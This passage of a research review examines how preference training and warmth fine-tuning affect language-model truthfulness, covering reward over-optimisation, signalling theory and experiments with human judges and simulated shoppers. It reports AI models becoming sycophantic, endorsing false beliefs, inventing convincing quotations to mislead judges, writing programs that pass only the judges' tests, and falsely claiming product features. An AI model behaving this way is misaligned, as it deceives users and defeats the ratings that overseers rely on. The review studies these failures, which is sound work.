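Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as when a chatbot's users supply the feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

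They did test how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Because the model was told which kind of answer to write, these scores show what the reward models favour but not how often a model would give such answers. A second test used best-of-N sampling from answers written without those instructions. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as predicted.

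By the same mathematics, the smallest correction that stops amplification is a fixed penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the battery example with q = 0.2, if the customer had suggested 90%, the penalty would be b − qc = 0.1. To apply it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement, which the model may learn to evade during tuning.

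### Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models make errors of their own, so a high score partly reflects the answer's quality and partly reflects how much the reward model has overrated it. The stronger the tuning, the more this overrating matters. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

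Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its scores "gold". They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

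The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve R = d(a − kd), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and k depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/2k. At twice that distance the gold score is back to its value before optimisation, and beyond that it is lower. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates per prompt and tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller k, so the decline came later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In the reinforcement learning runs, the divergence penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

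Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Random errors in the reward model do not explain the decline. In the simple case that the researchers analysed, such errors make the true gain smaller than the reward model predicts, but never negative.

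*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theory in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the maximum gain the data allows by only about 41%. Moving the model further than the data can support adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this rule closely.

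In both studies the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because human labellers sometimes choose something that only looks like what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More data cannot remove that kind of error. In the battery example the reward already equals the raters' average approval, so more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of b − qc.

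### Cheap talk and the cost of lying

The analysis so far assumes that the audience does not adapt. But a customer who has heard many sales pitches may not fully believe a promise of 90%, and economists have studied what a speaker can achieve when listeners are sceptical in this way. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information that a receiver needs, where the two want somewhat different things. Economists call the sender's messages "cheap talk" because sending them does not directly affect either party's payoff and the receiver cannot verify them.

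In the standard example, the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add the bias to each one, so exact reports cannot be credible. With a bias of 0.12, the sender can credibly report only whether the state is below or above 0.26. The receiver then picks the middle of the reported interval, 0.13 or 0.63. When the state is 0.26, the sender wants an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both. The sender prefers 0.13 for lower states and 0.63 for higher ones, so it never gains by naming the wrong interval. A smaller bias makes more and narrower intervals possible.

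This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The conflict of interest leaves the receiver with less information but does not lead to false beliefs.

Lying usually has consequences for real speakers, such as a fine after an audit, the effort of faking the books or a bad conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models these as a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates, and receivers correct for it. Exaggeration persists because receivers would assume a truthful report was exaggerated too, and infer something lower than the truth. As the penalty rises, reports approach the truth. In the battery example, qc plays the same role as this penalty, but a customer who takes 90% at face value doesn't correct for exaggeration as Kartik's receivers do, and so is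 misled.

### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the sender's position and collected 39,569 messages. Each time, the model received the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The researchers measured how much information about the state the messages carried, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The table leaves out Llama 3.3 70B because it broke the required format too often.

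| Sender's bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models were hardly ever vague. They typically reported the state plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would report 0.62. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts.

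Some of the models could describe the equilibrium when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. When the researchers then gave a number of intervals too large for any equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of messages, which suggests that it was calculating. The other models almost never did, so they may have been reproducing a known formula.

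The paper's title describes the models too favourably. Their messages inform a receiver who knows the bias and subtracts it, as the statistical receiver in the experiment had in effect learned to do. But if the message is a report of the state, 0.62 is false, and the model had the true figure in its prompt. A person who believed the reported figure would choose exactly the action the sender wanted.

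The experiment is also weak evidence of restraint, because vagueness would not have benefited the sender. Against this receiver, with a bias of 0.12, a sender who reveals everything loses an average of 0.014 per message, while one who uses the two intervals loses 0.050. The models were also not trained on the game's payoffs, so the results describe their default behaviour, not what they would learn if rewarded for influencing the receiver.

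### Persuasion without lying

A sender who never lies can still steer a rational receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of the investigation truthfully, but can choose what to investigate.

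With no investigation the judge convicts nobody, and with a perfect one the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still cannot do better. The verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, no more than if the judge had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

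The judge's belief is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in 40, so it still averages the original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that every honest investigation leaves the average belief unchanged, and that this is the only limit on which beliefs a sender can produce. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts whenever the belief reaches a threshold.

In experiments that score the average change in belief, a listener who starts with accurate beliefs and allows for the speaker's motives would show no average change. If a chatbot does produce one, either it has corrected a mistaken starting belief with true information, or people have accepted false claims or failed to allow for what it left out. Wei and colleagues based their persuasion game loosely on this theory, but their reward depends only on the outcome and does not enforce the theory's rule against false reports.

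It is not obvious which economic theory suits a chatbot. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender must commit to an investigation before seeing the result, and the receiver, a judge in their example, must know what the investigation was. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer a cheap-talk model, because a language model writes its message after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that users can verify. Training does fix a model's habits before any conversation begins, which is a kind of commitment, but users rarely know what those habits are, so they are less informed than the judge.

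### Indifference to truth

Both economic theories assume that the sender knows the facts and shapes a message around them. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a speaker who does not care about the facts. He retells a story about Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein objected because she was not even trying to describe her feeling accurately.

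Frankfurt takes "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. A liar must think he knows the truth to replace it with something else, whereas a bullshitter needs no view of the truth and may happen to say something true.

In the battery example, if raters never catch the error, q is zero and the reward is b whether the claim is true or false. The reward is then indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, although the tuned model need not be. A chatbot that tells every customer 90% because that figure increases sales will be right about some batteries and wrong about others. The MASK procedure would count a lie only where the chatbot's neutral answer differed, and would not detect that the chatbot gave the figure regardless of the battery. Detecting this requires checking across many questions whether a model's assertions vary with its beliefs, which the "Bullshit Index"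 used in later experiments is designed to do.

### Predictions for the experiments

| Account | What tuning should do | What should reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raters miss errors | Increase false answers where raters catch few errors and reduce them where raters catch many | Better checking, or true answers that are just as appealing |
| Over-optimised reward model | Improve answers at first, then make them worse by the raters' own standards | More comparisons, a larger reward model or less tuning |
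| Cheap talk | Make messages vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge | Closer interests |
| Costly lying | Produce exaggeration | Higher penalties or more frequent checks |
| Bayesian persuasion | Keep each claim true but select which facts come out | Access to the facts left out |
| Bullshit | Weaken the link between a model's assertions and its beliefs | A reward that depends on truth |

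Several of these accounts predict lower accuracy, and new human ratings can help distinguish them. If a reward model has been over-optimised, people should rate the final answers lower than earlier ones. If the original raters missed errors, new raters working under the same conditions should rate the final answers higher, and lower their ratings only when they have the time or means to check the answers. Selective use of true facts could be detected only by measuring what the audience ends up believing or by comparing the answers with the facts available to the model.

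## Experiments on preference training

Some researchers have studied the comparisons used in preference training. Others have trained models on human or simulated preferences and measured accuracy before and after. Some of these models became more truthful, and others became much less truthful.

### Agreeable answers and correct ones

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model used these descriptions to predict the workers' choices and was right on 71.3% of the comparisons it had not seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

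Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of workers' choices, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, so the analysis could not detect errors that GPT-4 missed.

To compare agreement and truth directly, the researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake, chosen as the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. As in the battery example, the truth did much better when it came in an equally appealing form. The explained correction usually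 beat the endorsement, but the endorsement still won 45% of the time on the misconceptions that Claude 2 was most inclined to believe.

Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the result does not test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users who hold a misconception would favour agreement more strongly.

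Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it was used to select the best of up to 32 replies, the selected replies gave in less often to wrong answers suggested by the user and repeated fewer of the user's own mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and praised whatever text they liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the reward model scored, the replies selected were less sycophantic. The reward model had therefore learned something about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

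The five assistants in the study are now several generations old. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied that the answer didn't seem right. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested later models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. They added combinations of commands, insults, conditional approval and demands to ignore contrary evidence, which lowered accuracy and made the models more likely to accept a wrong answer from the user. More advanced models were sometimes more susceptible. The experiment tested only finished models, so it cannot show whether preference training or another stage made them susceptible. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, reviewed the evidence available by October 2026 and found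 few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

### Wording that affects raters

The wording of an answer affects how many of its errors raters notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to score the overall quality of 900 texts and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source text lowered it much less.

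They then used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and marked the errors in a sample of the texts for comparison. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts and fewer in tentative ones. The workers also thought tentative texts contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Tentative texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. In the worked example, assertiveness would lower q, the chance that a rater catches an error, so training can favor a confident tone even if nobody likes confidence for its own sake.

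Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but this does not show which caused the other. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. They called this finding preliminary because the models came from different companies and training data. In "Relying on the Unreliable" (2024), Zhou and colleagues later found the same bias in preference data, where raters marked down expressions of uncertainty.

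Raters also favor certain small habits of wording. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that contrast a claim with a rejected alternative, such as "rather than", in four public preference datasets, two rated by people and two by GPT-4 or GPT-4o. With length held constant, answers that contained "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen in the two human-rated datasets. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, 37% higher odds would mean a 58% chance of being chosen. GPT-4o's preference was weaker (9% higher odds), and GPT-4 showed none.

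In one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, each model was given a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, before it wrote an answer. Compared with the helpfulness principle, the honesty principle raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of the more emphatic "not only X but Y" by 32%. An instruction to state a level of confidence did not increase any of these forms. The models, all from 2023, were thus more likely to reject or correct an alternative when told to be honest. Zamaraeva and colleagues measured only wording, not whether the answers were more accurate. A preference in the data also may not carry over to the trained model. Papers written by Tülu 3 8B contained "rather than" no more often after preference training than before it.

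### Gains in truthfulness from InstructGPT onwards

In the first large experiment, Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, their preference-trained version of GPT-3, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The gain was as large on questions that had not been selected for being difficult for GPT-3. On tasks where the prompt supplied the text to work from, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Only the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than its GPT-3 counterpart.

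OpenAI's announcement of these models, "Aligning language models to follow instructions", gave separate results for each stage of tuning, averaged over model sizes.

| Stage | Fabrication on supplied-text tasks | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41% | 22% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 21% |
| After preference training | 17% | 41% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for the whole fall in fabrication, and preference training then reversed part of it. On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning made almost no difference, while preference training nearly doubled the score. Avoiding popular misconceptions and keeping to a supplied text are evidently separate skills, so a developer can't judge one from the score on the other.

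Later models showed the same gain on TruthfulQA. In Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33% before tuning and 57% after supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. The 2024 report on Tülu 3 separates the two stages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, preference training raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1, while the score on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure people and things, stayed at 29.3. Preference training evidently made the model better at rejecting misconceptions without improving its recall of obscure facts.

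In "More RLHF, More Trust?" (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, using both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. They then tested the models on toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell by about a quarter on average, although the models got better at recognising unethical actions.

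Model size alone cannot explain the conflict, since Llama 2 improved at 7 billion parameters. The preference comparisons probably matter more. Li and colleagues used a general dataset and did not ask anyone to check facts, whereas GPT-4o rated the Tülu 3 answers on honesty and truthfulness as well as helpfulness. The scoring also differed, because Li and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA while InstructGPT wrote its own answers. A model can learn to write safer answers without getting better at ranking a list of options.

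### Loss of calibration

A model's confidence can become less reliable even when its accuracy stays the same. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it assigns 80% probability to its answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), this error rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it on a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

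The ideal solution described in the theory section would produce this effect. Suppose a model assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 70% to one answer and 30% to another. If tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by 7.4 because raters prefer how it sounds, its probability rises to 95%. Tuning has added no information about which answer is correct, and the new probabilities combine the model's original estimates with raters' preferences.

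Some of the harm that preference training does to calibration is easy to undo. In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference-trained models were overconfident, but that flattening all their probabilities with a single adjustment largely corrected this. In "Just Ask for Calibration" (2023), Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence in words or numbers. This stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, often with about half the error. Preference training can distort stated confidence too. In "Taming Overconfidence in LLMs" (2024), Leng and colleagues reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

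Newer open models also lose calibration. In "Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models" (2025), Xiao and colleagues found overconfidence after preference training in several of them, including one built on Llama 3.1, and reduced it with further fine-tuning on questions with known answers. Loss of calibration is one of the more consistent findings about preference training, but it concerns confidence and does not imply that a model answers fewer questions correctly or says things it takes to be false.

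### Models that convinced hurried judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the reading test, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

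The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

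| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. True correctness hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward it was about 52% before training and 50% after, no better than guessing between two options. The judges kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

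Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent and contained plausible invented quotations and statistics. The model's wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

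Wen and colleagues also trained models on a better reward, which credited only correct options in the reading test and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the judges' approval of wrong answers increased far less. Because the reward ignored the arguments in the reading test, they were often unconvincing even when the answer was right, and judges more often said they were unsure. In programming, the judges' confidence more closely matched whether the programs were correct.

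### A failed replication

Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI wanted to build on this work and found serious problems in the code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that the training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments). By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Neither reward model received any of the story, so the rewards could not reflect whether an answer was correct, and the model could not learn to answer correctly. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

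They then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, asking the model to reason before answering, and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they used Llama 3.1 without the full stories, correctness stayed close to chance.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned either feature and presented its setup as ordinary practice.

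The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard preference training has this effect. It does not overturn the measurements of the judges, who had the whole passage and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the trials with people, and they reran only one of the three setups. The flaws in the programming result are less serious. The training program truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. The original experiment is best read as showing what happens when a reward contains almost no information about truth, which may be close to what happens in some real training on difficult questions.

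### Indifference to truth in a simulated shop

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how preference training changes what a shopping assistant claims when the customer cannot check it. The customer asks for a feature, such as 5G support, and sees only the prices of three products. The assistant sees the shop's information about each one. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it or had no information listed. They recorded the assistant's claims before and after training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

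| What the assistant saw | Claimed the feature was present, before → after | Gave the correct status, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the assistant has no information, the correct report is that it does not know. If the three situations are equally common, the share of correct reports falls from 71% to 44% after training. Accuracy improved for products that had the feature, so the decline comes entirely from products that lacked it and cases where information was missing. Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased deception more where the model had no information. The odds ratios they tested support this, but the rate of false claims rose more when the feature was absent (nearly sixfold) than when information was missing (about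 fourfold).

To measure indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense, they introduced the Bullshit Index. For each statement, the model's belief p is the probability it assigns to the statement being true when it answers a separate multiple-choice question. Its claim is either "true" or "false". The index is

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim:

r = (average p behind "true" claims − average p behind "false" claims) / σ × √(s(1 − s))

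Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and s is the share of claims that are "true". If claims follow beliefs closely, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. If the model consistently says the opposite of what it believes, r is near −1 and the index is also near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. An index near 1 means that claims have little or no linear relation to beliefs. Liang and colleagues found greater indifference after preference training. They attribute the increase to the model no longer reporting what it knew, because its beliefs, measured separately, had changed much less than its claims.

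The index captures part of Frankfurt's idea but fails in some simple cases. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- A model that says "true" whenever its belief is above 50% scores 0.13.
- A model that says "true" unless its belief is below 10% scores 0.48. Its claims depend entirely on its beliefs, so it exaggerates without being indifferent.
- A model that tells half its customers the truth and the other half the reverse scores 1, the same as one that tosses a coin, although it consults its belief every time.
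- A model that always says "true" is the plainest case of indifference, but it has no score, because there are no "false" claims to compare.

A rise in the index can therefore reflect exaggeration or selective lying as well as indifference. Loss of calibration could also change the index even if the model tells customers the same things, because the beliefs are probabilities from the tuned model. For these reasons the table of claims is better evidence than the index. Training weakened the link between facts and claims but did not remove it. Before training, the assistant was 76 points more likely to claim a feature when it was present than when it was absent, and afterwards it was 30 points more likely.

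Liang and colleagues also tested for bullshit, including paltering (making true statements that are meant to mislead), in 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant. Their models paltered more often, and in more harmful ways, after preference tuning. A language model labelled the responses and matched the majority verdict of human readers 70 to 90% of the time. But the readers barely agreed with one another beyond chance, so these categories are much less reliable than the record of whether an assistant claimed a feature that was absent. The researchers compared only Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after training. They tested larger models only in their finished form, to study the effects of prompting and how the models answered questions on political topics.

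### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict depends on whether the person or model giving the reward could check the answers. In Liang's shop experiment, the customer could see only prices, and false claims about missing features rose from 12% to 68%. In Wen's reading test, the reward model did not have the story, and accuracy stayed at chance. When Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both models, accuracy rose by 23 points. InstructGPT's labellers could compare a summary with its source text, and the model's fabrication rate was half that of GPT-3.

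Access to the facts is not enough to prevent fabrication, as InstructGPT fabricated more after its second stage of tuning than after its first. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and fuller answers offer more chances to add something unsupported. They also report that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much on simple questions, probably because the labellers had been told to reward humility, whereas Hosking and colleagues observed assertiveness in Llama 2. Paid raters with instructions also differ from ordinary users, who click on the reply they like. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

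The measured effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. InstructGPT looks much more truthful when compared with raw GPT-3, which imitates internet text, including its misconceptions. Developers now usually start preference training from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the relevant comparison is between the last two rows of the InstructGPT table, where one measure improved and the other got worse.

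Most of these experiments measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about honesty. A model that answers more TruthfulQA questions correctly may have stopped repeating falsehoods it never believed, or it may have learned what raters count as true. Liang's experiment is the clearest evidence of reduced honesty, because the assistant often contradicted the correct information in its prompt.

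Few of the comparisons change only one thing at a time. Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories for both the model and the reward model, so the gain may come as much from the model finding the answer more easily as from the reward model recognising it better. Wen's programming control is cleaner because it kept the same starting model and problems and changed only the reward, from passing the two easiest tests to passing all of them. The programs improved under the stricter reward, and the judges became better at telling which ones worked.

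## Experiments that make models sound warmer or more human

Raters in preference training score whole answers, so their scores don't separate tone from accuracy. Other researchers have changed the tone of the training answers while trying to keep the content the same, then tested the model's accuracy. The main experiments use supervised fine-tuning, with no raters or reward model, so a loss of accuracy cannot come from errors that raters missed. It must come from the tone or from some other effect of fine-tuning, and two papers from 2026 disagree about which.

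### Training on warmer answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The training data came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping the exact meaning and the facts. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

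The researchers used an automatic score called SocioT Warmth to check that the models had become warmer. The score uses a small language model, GPT-2, to estimate how much more likely a text is to follow "My friend said" (or lover, mentor or idol) than "The stranger said" (or enemy, examiner or dictator). Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

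The models then answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if a user were asking about a relative). They also answered 125 items from MASK that invite disinformation, a set the researchers call Disinfo. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers. Refusals counted only on Disinfo, where they were marked correct.

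The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and tasks.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, some described the user's relationship to the chatbot or how much was at stake, and some stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

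| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 pp |
| Any emotion | 8.9 pp |
| Sadness | 11.9 pp |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 pp |
| A false belief | 11.0 pp |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 pp |

False beliefs also misled the original models, so the table shows only the warm models' additional errors. The gap was widest where a correct answer would disappoint or contradict someone. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this because warm language in human writing often accompanies white lies and softened truths, so a model that learns the language may also learn the behaviour. If the warm models had simply forgotten facts, their accuracy would probably have fallen by a similar amount whether or not the user was sad, although a model that is less sure of its facts might also give in more easily.

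### Why the headline figure is larger than the averages

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in the article run from 4.9 points, for plain TriviaQA questions, to 12.1 points, for questions with both a false belief and an emotion. They do not explain which results the abstract's range covers.

It most likely describes particular models under the harder conditions. The five models differed widely. In a chart of three of them, the scale reaches a loss of about 6 points for GPT-4o and about 25 for Qwen 2.5 32B. An average over both hides this difference. For an ordinary question with nothing added, the better estimate is 7.43 points, or about seven more wrong answers in every hundred.

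The relative increase is larger, averaging 60% across the four tasks, because some of the original error rates were low. For instance, an increase from 5% to 10% doubles the error rate but adds only 5 percentage points.

### The cold-style control

The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

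In the most informative check, the researchers also fine-tuned three of the five models (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

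Instructing these three models to be warm, with no training, also tended to lower accuracy. The drop was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, though it reached 14 points for Qwen 32B when users stated false beliefs.

### The reply: fine-tuning without a change of tone

Ibrahim and colleagues did not train any model on the original conversations, and cold replies are not a neutral baseline. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, in three versions. One kept the original replies, and another used Ibrahim's instructions for warmth. In the third, "adaptive" version, the tone depended on the subject: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical or risky topics, and warm for emotional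 ones.

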